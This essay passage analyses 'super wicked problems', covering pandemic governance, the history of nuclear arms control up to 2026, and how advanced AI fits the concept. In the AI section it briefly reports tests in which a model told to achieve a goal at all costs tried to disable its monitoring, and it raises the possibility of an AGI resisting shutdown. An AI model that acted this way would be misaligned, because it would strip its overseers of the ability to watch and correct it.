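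The lack of a central authority also did harm. *Unhealthy geopolitics* observed that no world government could impose uniform health measures and that states reacted individually. The World Health Organization (WHO) can advise countries but not command them. Its emergency committee first met on 22 January 2020, but did not agree that the outbreak was an international emergency until 30 January, when the virus had reached 18 countries outside China. Auld and colleagues trace this caution to rules that governments rewrote after the SARS outbreak of 2003. During that outbreak, travel and trade bans had punished countries for reporting cases, so the new rules discouraged such bans and made an emergency harder to declare.

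A single government still had far more control over the virus than it has over the climate. New Zealand kept most infections out by closing its borders, but eliminating its own emissions would hardly change its climate. In the ten-country example, a country that acts alone gives up 4 and gets back 1. In a pandemic, it may get back more than 4 by protecting its own people, whatever the other nine do.

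Discounting of the future is harder to assess. Auld and colleagues find it in Italian and American politicians who hesitated to restrict daily life, but also in governments that acted strongly and may have neglected less visible harms, such as domestic violence and suicide among young people. If doing too little and doing too much both count as irrational discounting, it is hard to imagine a government that doesn't do it.

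Auld and colleagues also had no settled science to measure policy against. In 2021 they criticised Sweden for keeping its mostly voluntary approach while its death rate exceeded its neighbours'. On several later counts of excess deaths from 2020 through 2022, Sweden did about as well as its neighbours or better. Experts can also disagree for non-scientific reasons. Auld and colleagues note that the Oxford epidemiologist Sunetra Gupta opposed strict quarantines largely because she gave more weight to their effects on inequality.

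The second feature fits the pandemic only in part. People who wanted the pandemic to end also helped spread the virus, but they did not share the danger equally. An unvaccinated 85-year-old who caught the original virus was more than a thousand times as likely to die as a 25-year-old. A student who went to a party was more like a firm that bears a small share of the harm it causes than like a weak-willed smoker.

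People could also quickly stop causing the problem. Many reduced their contacts in March 2020 before governments told them to, whereas a commuter who wants to stop burning petrol may need a different car or home. The most important remedy, vaccines, came from companies whose business had not spread the virus. Regulators authorised the vaccines within a year, and the manufacturers had a clear incentive to sell them. An oil company that develops a substitute for oil has to consider how the substitute will affect the rest of its business.

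Whether the people who created the hazard also supplied the remedy depends on where the virus came from, which is still disputed. The second feature would apply to virologists far more literally than it does to travellers if the virus escaped from a laboratory that studied coronaviruses to prevent outbreaks, but not if it came from a market.

The pandemic also tested Rittel and Webber's claim that every wicked problem is essentially unique. Schiefloe (2020), in *The Corona crisis*, thought the claim held and concluded that standard analytical techniques could not deal with the pandemic. But South Korea, which had strengthened its disease agency after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and Singapore, which revived a committee structure from its experience of SARS, both responded quickly. Experience of earlier outbreaks also misled governments. They screened airport passengers for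 fever because that had suited SARS, but people without symptoms could spread COVID-19.

Mistakes of this kind led Auld and colleagues to revise their advice about making policy hard to reverse. Officials in Thailand installed foot-operated lifts when scientists believed the virus spread mainly by touch, and had already spent the money when the evidence changed. Auld and colleagues now recommend "thermostatic institutions", which keep a goal fixed and adjust the measures used to reach it, as a central bank changes interest rates to keep inflation near its target. They also added a fourth diagnostic question, whether the policy that becomes entrenched serves the intended outcome.

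### Four ways to look at one forest

*The Tragedy of the Diffusion of the Commons Metaphor* (Cashore and Bernstein, 2018) explains the reasoning behind Cashore's four types of problem. A forest with valuable timber and a rare owl could fit any of them.

| Conception | Question about the forest | Usual approach |
|---|---|---|
| Commons | How can loggers avoid cutting trees faster than they grow back? | Rules of access |
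| Optimization | Which mix of timber and wildlife brings the greatest total benefit? | Cost-benefit analysis |
| Compromise | What will loggers, residents and conservationists all accept? | Negotiation |
| Prioritization | What does the owl need in order to survive? | Work back from that need |

Cashore and Bernstein accept that commons problems exist, but they object to treating every environmental problem as one. Cod fishing off Newfoundland was a commons problem. Canadian scientists warned that boats were taking too many fish, and when the stock collapsed, almost nobody was better off in the long run. Elinor Ostrom's 1990 book was about how to keep small-scale renewable resources economically viable, and it left out cases in which some people had much more power than others to do harm. The owl may have no economic value, and a well-managed timber plantation could satisfy every logger and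 still leave it nowhere to nest.

They group climate change with the owl and argue that policies that start from people's economic interests tend to protect what causes it. They think the spread of methods designed for commons problems helps explain why scholars call the Paris Agreement transformative while admitting that it will probably miss its targets.

Their best evidence that prioritization can work is the American Endangered Species Act of 1973. It requires agencies to protect listed species, and the timber industry could not stop it from restricting logging in the spotted owl's forests.

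However, the table sorts ways of looking at a problem, and the same forest appears in every row. Someone who moves climate change from the first row to the last has decided that certain losses are unacceptable, almost regardless of the sacrifice needed to prevent them. That may be the right decision, but it is a moral judgement that no research into the problem's structure can produce. Even the temperature limits came from negotiation, which belongs in the third row. Whichever row one prefers, countries still have an incentive to let others pay for emissions cuts.

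Cashore and Bernstein classify super wicked problems as a type of prioritization problem. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, governments weighed lives against schooling and income, and Auld and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance whether saving lives should come first. If a government may legitimately decide that saving lives should not come first, then either a pandemic is not a super wicked problem or some super wicked problems are not prioritization problems.

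### A definition, a checklist or four difficulties

Only climate change clearly fits the definition set by the four features, and one other problem fits it loosely. The features can also be misleading as a checklist. Auld and colleagues find all four in both climate change and COVID-19, but recommend measures that are hard to reverse for climate change and easy to change for COVID-19. The shared label is therefore little help in deciding how easy a measure should be to change.

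The features work best as four separate difficulties, each of which can block the usual remedy for another.

| Difficulty | Usual remedy | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Little time | Emergency orders | Nobody can give orders to everyone |
| No central authority | Trust built over years | There is little time |
| Short-sighted policy | A body that can ignore immediate costs | The people who must create and obey it pay those costs |
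| Causers design the solution | An outsider sets the target and measures the harm | Nobody can appoint the outsider |

If the four features block one another's remedies, problems that have all four should be harder to solve than the features' separate effects would suggest. Suppose governments solve 80 per cent of the problems that have only one feature. If the features do not affect one another, governments should still solve about 41 per cent of the problems that have all four, since 0.8⁴ is 0.41. If the features block one another's remedies, the success rate should be far lower, and a problem that lacks even one feature should be much easier to solve, because one of the remedies will work.

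Several cases fit the idea that the four features make a problem harder to solve. Politicians who are tempted to cause inflation can hand control of interest rates to a central bank, because the state has the authority to create one. American nuclear operators police one another, backed by a regulator. The ozone treaty had no world government to enforce it, but it dealt with a small number of producers who could profit from substitutes. These examples are weak evidence, because they are easy to pick with hindsight and because all of these problems were far cheaper to deal with than climate change. Replacing the world's energy supply might take decades even if none of the four features were present.

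A fairer test would be a problem with all four features but a modest cost. Antibiotic resistance is a good candidate. It killed more than a million people in 2021, and each new drug loses its power as people use it. Doctors, patients and farmers speed up resistance even though they depend on the drugs, no world authority controls prescriptions, and the benefits of restraint come later than its drawbacks. British farmers more than halved their use of antibiotics between 2014 and 2022, largely through targets that the industry set under government pressure, but global consumption has continued to rise. If countries keep making progress individually but little together, expense alone will not explain why super wicked problems last.

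## Nuclear weapons: the states that built them as authors of their control

The people and states that built nuclear weapons have also written most of the plans for controlling them. No established scholar seems to have called nuclear weapons a super wicked problem, but the comparison is useful because the weapons have existed for eighty years, long enough to see what became of their builders' proposals.

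### What the Chicago scientists proposed

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and Szilard was trying to stop the American government from dropping the bomb on Japan without warning.

He belonged to a committee of seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. James Franck, a Nobel prize-winning physicist, chaired the committee. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the laboratory's staff began a flurry of activity after hearing on 2 June what the government's advisers had concluded. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) adds that the Chicago laboratory had finished its main task, so its scientists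 had more time for second thoughts than colleagues still making the bomb.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, considered three ways in which the United States might stay safe without an international agreement, and rejected them all:

1. It could keep the science secret. But physicists everywhere knew the basic facts, and the Soviet Union could repeat the work within a few years.
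2. It could buy up the world's uranium. But the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and very probably had some of its own.
3. It could build more bombs than anyone else. But a rival that feared being outnumbered would be tempted to strike first, and the attacker has a greater advantage in nuclear war than in any other kind.

The Franck Report of June 1945 estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little over four years later.

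An agreement would need trust, and the committee thought a surprise attack on a Japanese city would destroy that trust. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States could use the bomb with the approval of those countries and the American public. The committee added that if the government thought international control was hopeless, it should not even hold a demonstration, because secrecy would delay the arms race.

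Franck and colleagues also sketched two methods of control. Resident inspectors could ration uranium ore so strictly that no country had enough for a bomb, but this would also rule out nuclear power. Or countries could use as much uranium as they liked while inspectors accounted for every pound, which would allow nuclear power but require more trust. They insisted on real checks in either case, since no country could stake its existence on another's signature.

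Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project, sent it on but complained in an accompanying letter that it left out the lives the bomb might save. Four days later, a panel of four leading project scientists, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, said they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The government's advisory committee then confirmed its earlier recommendation to use the bomb without warning. The Chicago scientists could not appeal to the public because their report was secret. Before the government released it in 1946, Manhattan Project officials required eight changes, according to the history blog Restricted Data.

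It is hard to say whether a demonstration would have led to an agreement. Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the bomb, so secrecy would have delayed the race less than the committee hoped, but Stalin did greatly speed up his programme after Hiroshima. The scientists were right about the arms race, but they had no power over the weapon they had made. The government controlled it and wanted to end the war.

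### An authority that would own the dangerous work

In January 1946 the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, to plan for international control. The committee turned to a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The group, which included Oppenheimer, finished what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March.

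The consultants first rejected a plain ban with inspections. A factory that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended. The inspectors would also always know less than the engineers they were checking, much as an agency knows less than the firm it regulates.

They proposed to divide nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. A new international body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium and thorium and run all the enrichment plants and reactors that could make bomb material. Countries and companies could do the safe work, such as research with small reactors, under licence.

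This division would have made cheating much easier to recognise. Since only the authority could mine or enrich uranium, anyone else caught doing so would be breaking the rules, whatever reason they gave. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs, and everyone would have some time to respond before it could build a bomb.

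The plan relied partly on "denaturing", mixing bomb material with similar atoms that make it unsuitable for weapons, but scientists soon acknowledged that this gave less protection than the public had understood. The plan also left open when the United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had.

### What Baruch changed and how Moscow answered

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to a new UN commission. Baruch thought it needed penalties, and on 14 June 1946 he proposed that any country that broke the rules should face swift and certain punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. He also preferred "dominion" over uranium mines to outright ownership, a change that suited the mining industry, which one of his advisers came from.

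Acheson thought the clause removing the veto added nothing and would almost certainly make the Soviet Union refuse the plan. Punishing a great power for building bombs would mean war, and losing a vote would not restrain a great power facing war. Baruch's supporters could answer that a treaty without penalties would not deter anybody.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. Countries would ban the bomb at once and, within three months of the treaty taking effect, destroy all existing bombs, which only the United States had at the time.

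| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | An international authority owns and runs it | The authority owns or manages it, with looser control of mines | Governments keep it |
| American bombs | Given up at a later, unspecified stage | Given up once controls and penalties are working | Destroyed within three months |
| Answer to cheating | Early warning, after which others decide | Certain punishment | National law and the Security Council |
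| Veto | Not discussed | Does not apply to punishment | Stays |

The commission approved a version of Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Talks continued without result. The Soviet nuclear test in 1949 ended any remaining chance of agreement, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

### Why the talks failed

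Each proposal asked the other side to take the first big risk. A simple calculation shows why both might refuse. Suppose a working agreement is worth 10 to each country, an arms race is worth −5, and giving up your weapons or your programme while the other side cheats is worth −20. If *q* is the chance that the other side cheats, going first is worth

10(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 10 − 30*q*,

which is better than an arms race only if *q* is below 0.5. Two countries that both want the agreement will therefore still end up in a race if each thinks the other more likely than not to cheat. Franck and colleagues had this situation in mind when they wrote that only a lack of trust, and not a lack of desire, could prevent an agreement.

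Historians disagree about whether the United States and the Soviet Union wanted international control of nuclear weapons. Some argue that American conduct ruined the chance of an agreement. Baruch insisted on his penalties, Congress passed a law that stopped the government from sharing nuclear knowledge, and the navy held a bomb test in the Pacific seventeen days after Baruch's speech. Others argue that nothing would have changed Stalin's mind. David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet bomb, describes how Stalin put his security chief in charge of a crash programme to build one within two weeks of Hiroshima. Barton Bernstein argued in the 1970s that neither government would take the risks that the other required.

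Zaidi and Dafoe wrote *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) to draw lessons for AI and similar technologies. They conclude that the failure of international control was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the American administration had given up any real hope by mid-1946. They warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, that this is a single case, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome.

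Their conclusion seems right about 1946, but it doesn't settle the question for 1944. That year Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, urged Churchill and Roosevelt to discuss control with Stalin before the bomb existed. The two leaders decided instead to have Bohr watched, in case he leaked secrets to the Russians. Nobody knows how Stalin would have replied, but by 1946 control threatened both the American monopoly on the bomb and the Soviet programme to build one.

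Still, the only government that then had the bomb officially proposed to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe find that such radical plans can win wide support when a technology is frightening enough, but that some of that support will be shallow or cynical.

### Five permitted possessors

After the Soviet Union, Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb within about a decade. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on little else, but both wanted to prevent this. In 1967 they presented identical drafts of what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and now has about 190 members.

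The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an unequal bargain. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as "nuclear-weapon states" and may keep their weapons for the time being. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

The American and Soviet drafts of 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and other countries without the bomb insisted on a binding duty, which became Article VI. It requires members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it has no deadline, inspectors or penalty. Each of the five can also block any amendment to the treaty, which is a stronger form of the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

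The countries without weapons had one way to put pressure on the five that had them, because the treaty would expire after 25 years unless members renewed it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it forever, in return for promises of progress on disarmament and a stronger system of conferences every five years. This was precommitment, but it bound the two sides unequally, because the countries without weapons made their own promise permanent and gave up their best chance to press the five to keep theirs.

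### What inspectors can and cannot check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count it, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They aim to notice quickly if a country removes a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb. The agency sets that quantity at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

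It is difficult to account for all the plutonium in a large plant. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the flow to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Cameras and seals reduce the danger, but this difficulty made Lilienthal's consultants want an international body to own such plants rather than just inspect them.

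The agency also used to inspect almost only what governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly working on enriching uranium, partly at a site they had visited regularly. Since 1997 countries have been able to sign an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access at short notice. More than 140 have brought one into force, but signing is voluntary.

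The IAEA has no right to count the warheads of the five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, and it can inspect only the civil sites those states choose to offer. It can inspect only particular sites in India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty. A member of the treaty can leave on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it would in 2003. If the IAEA finds that a country has broken the rules, it can report this to the UN Security Council, where the same five states each have a veto.

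### What the treaty achieved

Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. They are the five plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and others ended their weapons programs before building a bomb.

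The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably only part of the reason more countries didn't build a bomb. Sweden decided that a bomb would make it less safe, and the United States threatened to stop protecting South Korea and Taiwan if they pursued one. But the treaty gave each country some assurance that its neighbours were not building a bomb, and it gave outsiders an agreed reason to object if they were.

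The record on disarmament is less clear. The world's total rose from about 38,000 warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986, so the arms race continued for sixteen years after governments promised to negotiate its end. By January 2025 the total was down to 12,241, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate quoted in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). That is more than four-fifths below the peak. Most of the fall followed from the end of the Cold War and from agreements between Washington and Moscow, which negotiated about their own weapons without any outside party.

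### The ban treaty and the possessors' reply

Many countries without nuclear weapons feel cheated. They kept their side of the bargain, the five still have their weapons, and a war between any two of them could kill people everywhere. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that smoke from cities burned in an American-Russian nuclear war could cause a famine that killed more than 5 billion people. As in the factory example, much of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the risk.

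In July 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that bans making, owning, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Only the Netherlands voted against it, and none of the nuclear-armed states took part. The American Scholar's *Our Nuclear Future* called the negotiations "deeply imperfect" because they arose from the major nuclear powers' hostility to a full disarmament convention. The treaty took effect in 2021 and has more than seventy members, none of which has nuclear weapons. Its supporters hope it will attach a stigma to nuclear weapons, as earlier treaties did to landmines.

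The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they did not intend to ever join. They argued that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and north Asia for seventy years, and that the ban did nothing about the security problems that made deterrence necessary. The nuclear-armed states also point to the tens of thousands of warheads they have dismantled.

This reply has some force. Fear of nuclear weapons probably made Soviet and American leaders more careful, though nobody can rerun the Cold War without the weapons to check. But if deterrence keeps the peace, Iran or Poland could use the same argument to justify building their own. The argument could also justify keeping the weapons indefinitely, since no state that has them has described security conditions in which it would give up its last one.

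Nuclear states also have no substitute for their weapons. DuPont could sell another refrigerant, but a government that gives up its bombs has nothing else that frightens an enemy as much. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, which considers nuclear institutions as models for governing AI, finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

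### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It counted each bomber as one warhead, which helps explain why experts put the true number at about 1,700 per country. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits.

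President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer and called for a better treaty that would include China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, as saying that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". China has more than 600 warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030, while the United States and Russia have about 4,000 each. China refuses to join talks until the other two have far fewer. Russia says any wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

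Each government therefore supports the version of arms control that would restrict its rivals most. This is Yandle's bootlegger problem among states, and it can be tested the same way, because a government that valued arms reduction for its own sake would also accept a treaty that gave it no advantage.

The two governments agreed in February to begin talks soon, but had not begun them by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they announced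 no plans for arms control talks.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that their statement helped prepare the way for a 1987 treaty that eliminated a category of missiles, and for the larger cuts of 1991. But American and Soviet negotiators were already meeting in Geneva when the two leaders made that statement, and the three governments of 2026 have no such talks.

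### A third failed review

The NPT's members met in New York for four weeks until 22 May 2026 to review the treaty, and for the third time in a row they failed to agree on a final document, having last agreed on one in 2010. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused to be singled out, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA inspection. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft to a vote and called the outcome "disastrous for this regime".

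Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) blames the conference's failure on a single regional dispute, like the failures in 2015 and 2022, and thinks such conferences should stop focusing on regional issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five states allowed nuclear weapons under the treaty, for resisting serious discussion of disarmament. The drafts support Chatham House's view. Geo News reports that diplomats had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, and the conference still failed. If the dispute over Iran had been the only obstacle, diplomats would have had less reason to weaken the rest of the text.

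The treaty remains in force without a final document, and inspections continue where countries allow them. The greater danger is that a country without nuclear weapons will conclude that it no longer benefits from the promise it made in 1970. What happened to Iran could encourage that conclusion, since two nuclear-armed states bombed sites that inspectors were supposed to be checking, while nobody has bombed North Korea since it left the treaty and built weapons.

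### How well the four features fit

The second feature fits nuclear weapons in Lazarus's sense but not in Levin's. The governments best placed to remove the danger created it, and they have little incentive to act because they believe the weapons protect them. But a commuter in Nairobi or Oslo does not add to the danger of nuclear war by going to work. Campaigners for the ban treaty can oppose nuclear weapons without changing their own lives, and the states that possess the weapons are distinct antagonists of the kind Levin and colleagues thought climate change lacked.

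Nuclear weapons only partly lack a central authority. The UN Security Council has imposed heavy sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, so weaker countries face an authority of sorts, though not always an effective one. The Council's five permanent members have no authority above them, because they can veto measures against themselves. They also have less control over one another than the owners of American reactors do, because no regulator can shut down an arsenal as it could a reactor.

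Irrational discounting of the future is harder to show in nuclear policy. The test that works best for climate change compares what governments do with what they promised, and the five nuclear-weapon states do badly on it. They accepted a duty to negotiate disarmament, and they are now replacing or enlarging their arsenals. But a government that believes deterrence will prevent a world war is not being short-sighted when it builds a submarine to last forty years. It may be wrong about the danger or insincere about its promise, but precommitment would not fix either problem.

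Short terms of office make the danger look smaller than it is. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, a president who serves four years faces a risk of about 4 per cent in that time, while a child who lives for a century faces a 63 per cent risk.

This arithmetic also shows why "time is running out" is doubtful here. If the risk is *p* every year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for *n* years is

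(1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Risk each year | No war in 10 years | No war in 50 years | No war in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |

Nobody knows the annual risk of nuclear war. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, estimated in 2008 that the risk from a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 was between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year, but such a crisis is only one of the ways a war could start. We can infer little from the absence of nuclear war since 1949, when a second country first had the bomb. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of 77 years without nuclear war would be 46 per cent, and even at 3 per cent it would be nearly 10 per cent. The risk has also varied, since a week in October 1962 was probably more dangerous than most decades.

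There is no deadline for reducing a constant risk of nuclear war. If the risk stays at 1 per cent a year, the world is as likely to avoid nuclear war over the next ten years as it was over the last ten, and a government that missed a chance to reduce the risk can still do so later. If governments halved the risk today, the chance of a century without nuclear war would rise from 37 to 61 per cent. If they waited ten years to halve it, the chance would still be 58 per cent. Delay is dangerous because war might come during those ten years, but it does not make the risk harder to reduce in the way that a year of emissions makes climate change harder to limit.

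Between 1945 and 1949, while only one country had the bomb, the world had a chance to agree on control, but time ran out. Something similar may be happening now on a smaller scale, if China's growing arsenal turns a negotiation between two countries into a harder one among three.

Apart from such moments, slow progress can work better for nuclear weapons than for a strict climate target. If the rist starts at 1 per cent a year and falls by a tenth every year, the yearly risks add up to 0.01/0.1, or 10 per cent, by the same sum that gave total emissions as *E*/*r*. The chance of never having a nuclear war would then be about 90 per cent. The cuts between 1986 and the early 2000s may have lowered the yearly risk. But the two largest arsenals now have no limits and no talks are under way, so there is little reason to think the risk is still falling.

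## How far advanced AI fits the definition

In *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, Gruetzemacher (2018) applied Levin and colleagues' four features to AI. At the time, AI programs could beat the best human players at Go but could not yet write a coherent essay. He was mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, though researchers disagree about the exact definition.

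### Three classes of AI problem

Gruetzemacher sorted the policy problems of AI into three classes. The lowest contains what he called ancillary problems, such as deciding who is responsible for an algorithm's mistakes. He considered these ordinary wicked problems. The second class contains job automation and the military use of AI, and the top class contains only AGI. He counted AGI, job automation and military AI as separate super wicked problems, for the reasons in this table.

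| Feature | AGI | Job automation | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little time | Most experts expect it within 100 years | 47 per cent of American jobs are at high risk within two decades | Armed forces already use autonomous drones |
| Causers are also solvers | Purchases of AI products help pay for further development | Regulation would hurt a country's own economy | States want the technology before they accept limits on it |
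| Weak central authority | No intergovernmental body works on it | No intergovernmental body works on it | Governments only discuss it, at a UN weapons convention |
| Discounting the future | People won't delay improvements to their lives | Voters and politicians prefer short-term gains | Governments pursue strategic advantage |

He argued that AGI is harder than the other two because it is entangled with both. Tiny military drones could spy on AI projects and steal their secrets. Mass unemployment could bring to power a populist government that might abandon its country's agreements on AI safety. He suggested that AGI might be a "super, super wicked problem", but added that the label hardly matters.

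Some of the entries are weak. The 47 per cent comes from the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated what share of jobs computers could technically take over, not what share would disappear. A deadline within the next hundred years is also a poor example of time running out. The entries for the second feature use it in different senses. Customers who help to pay for AGI resemble Levin and colleagues' commuters, while states that want weapons before they accept limits resemble the countries Lazarus described, which could act but have little reason to.

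Gruetzemacher's two comparisons with climate change have lasted better. He pointed out that nobody knows when the most serious AI problems will arrive, and thought this kind of uncertainty was new among super wicked problems. He also thought some may lose from cooperation on AI, whereas everyone gains from cooperation on the climate.

### Is AI wicked in the original sense?

Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, found all ten of Rittel and Webber's features in AGI. (Doker wrote that nobody had applied the theory of wicked problems to AGI, apparently unaware of Gruetzemacher.) Several features fit well. If AGI is an engineering problem, the remedy is better algorithms, but if it is a problem of who holds power, better algorithms may make it worse. People also disagree about the values an AI system should follow. MIT researchers asked people around the world whom a driverless car should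 save in a crash, and the preference for saving the young over the old varied greatly by region.

Other features fit less well, because Doker applies them to the technology instead of the policy problem. For Rittel and Webber, the missing stopping rule meant that planners couldn't tell when they had solved a problem. Doker takes it to mean that AGI might keep improving itself and resist attempts to switch it off. As an early sign of this, Doker cites tests in which OpenAI's o1 model, told to achieve a goal at all costs, tried to disable its monitoring in 5 per cent of cases. This is a reason to worry about AI, but it has little to do with whether a regulator can know when its work is finished.

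The most important feature for the remedy is that every solution is a one-shot operation. Doker illustrates it with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users taught it to write racist messages within hours, and Microsoft shut it down. Doker points out that an AGI might not allow a shutdown, but Microsoft was able to correct its mistake with Tay. Doker recommends "adaptive" governance, with rules that regulators revise as they learn. A 2024 study of AI assistants by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, excerpted in PromptRiskDB's *Institutional responsibilities*, similarly recommends solving wicked problems step by step, using feedback from each attempt. This is good advice as long as mistakes are recoverable, so it suits today's systems better than the AGI that Doker describes.

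In *Solving for X?* (2021), Liu and Maas argue that most work on AI governance starts from problems somebody has already defined, such as how to insure driverless cars. They call this "problem-solving" and consider it necessary but insufficient. They want more "problem-finding", which they divide into two levels. The first looks for ways AI could disrupt governance itself, for instance if new capabilities made a whole area of law unworkable. The second considers which long-term paths a society might take and which it should avoid. This is a sensible way to divide research, but it gives little help to a government that already knows of more problems than it can handle.

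*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reviews research up to January 2023 on ten problems that the world would need to solve for AI to have turned out well by 2050, and concludes that suitably precise versions of them are not wicked. Engineers trying to overcome a particular limitation of current AI can agree on a test and check whether they have passed it. Leech and colleagues accept that the problems involving human values are more plausibly wicked. A democrat would see a technology that helps voters hold a government to account as progress, but a ruler who wants to use AI for surveillance would not.

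Their argument works for the engineering problems. For the others, making the problem precise means first agreeing whose values count, and Rittel and Webber thought this was where planners got stuck. But a precise problem can still be super wicked. Suppose governments agree that no company may release a model that gives an amateur reliable instructions for making a dangerous virus. Experts could test models against that rule, at least roughly, but governments would still need to act in time and find someone to enforce it.

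### A deadline nobody can calculate

Dividing the remaining carbon budget by annual emissions gives an estimate of when it will run out. AI has no such budget, and the nearest substitute is the trend in what models can do. METR, an American research organisation, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have since estimated a doubling time of about four months.

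If the horizon is *H* today and doubles every *d* months, it reaches a longer task *X* after

*t* = *d* × log₂(*X*/*H*)

months. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. The table starts from 16 hours in that month and shows how long the trend would take to reach tasks that occupy a person for a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours).

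| Doubling time | Until month-long tasks | Until year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 196 days | 22 months | 45 months |

If the trend continues, AI will reach year-long tasks between late 2027 and the end of 2029. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, so the starting point could be badly wrong. But this matters less than the choice of trend, which moves the later date by two years. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours, every date in the table would be one doubling time earlier, or about four months in the middle row.

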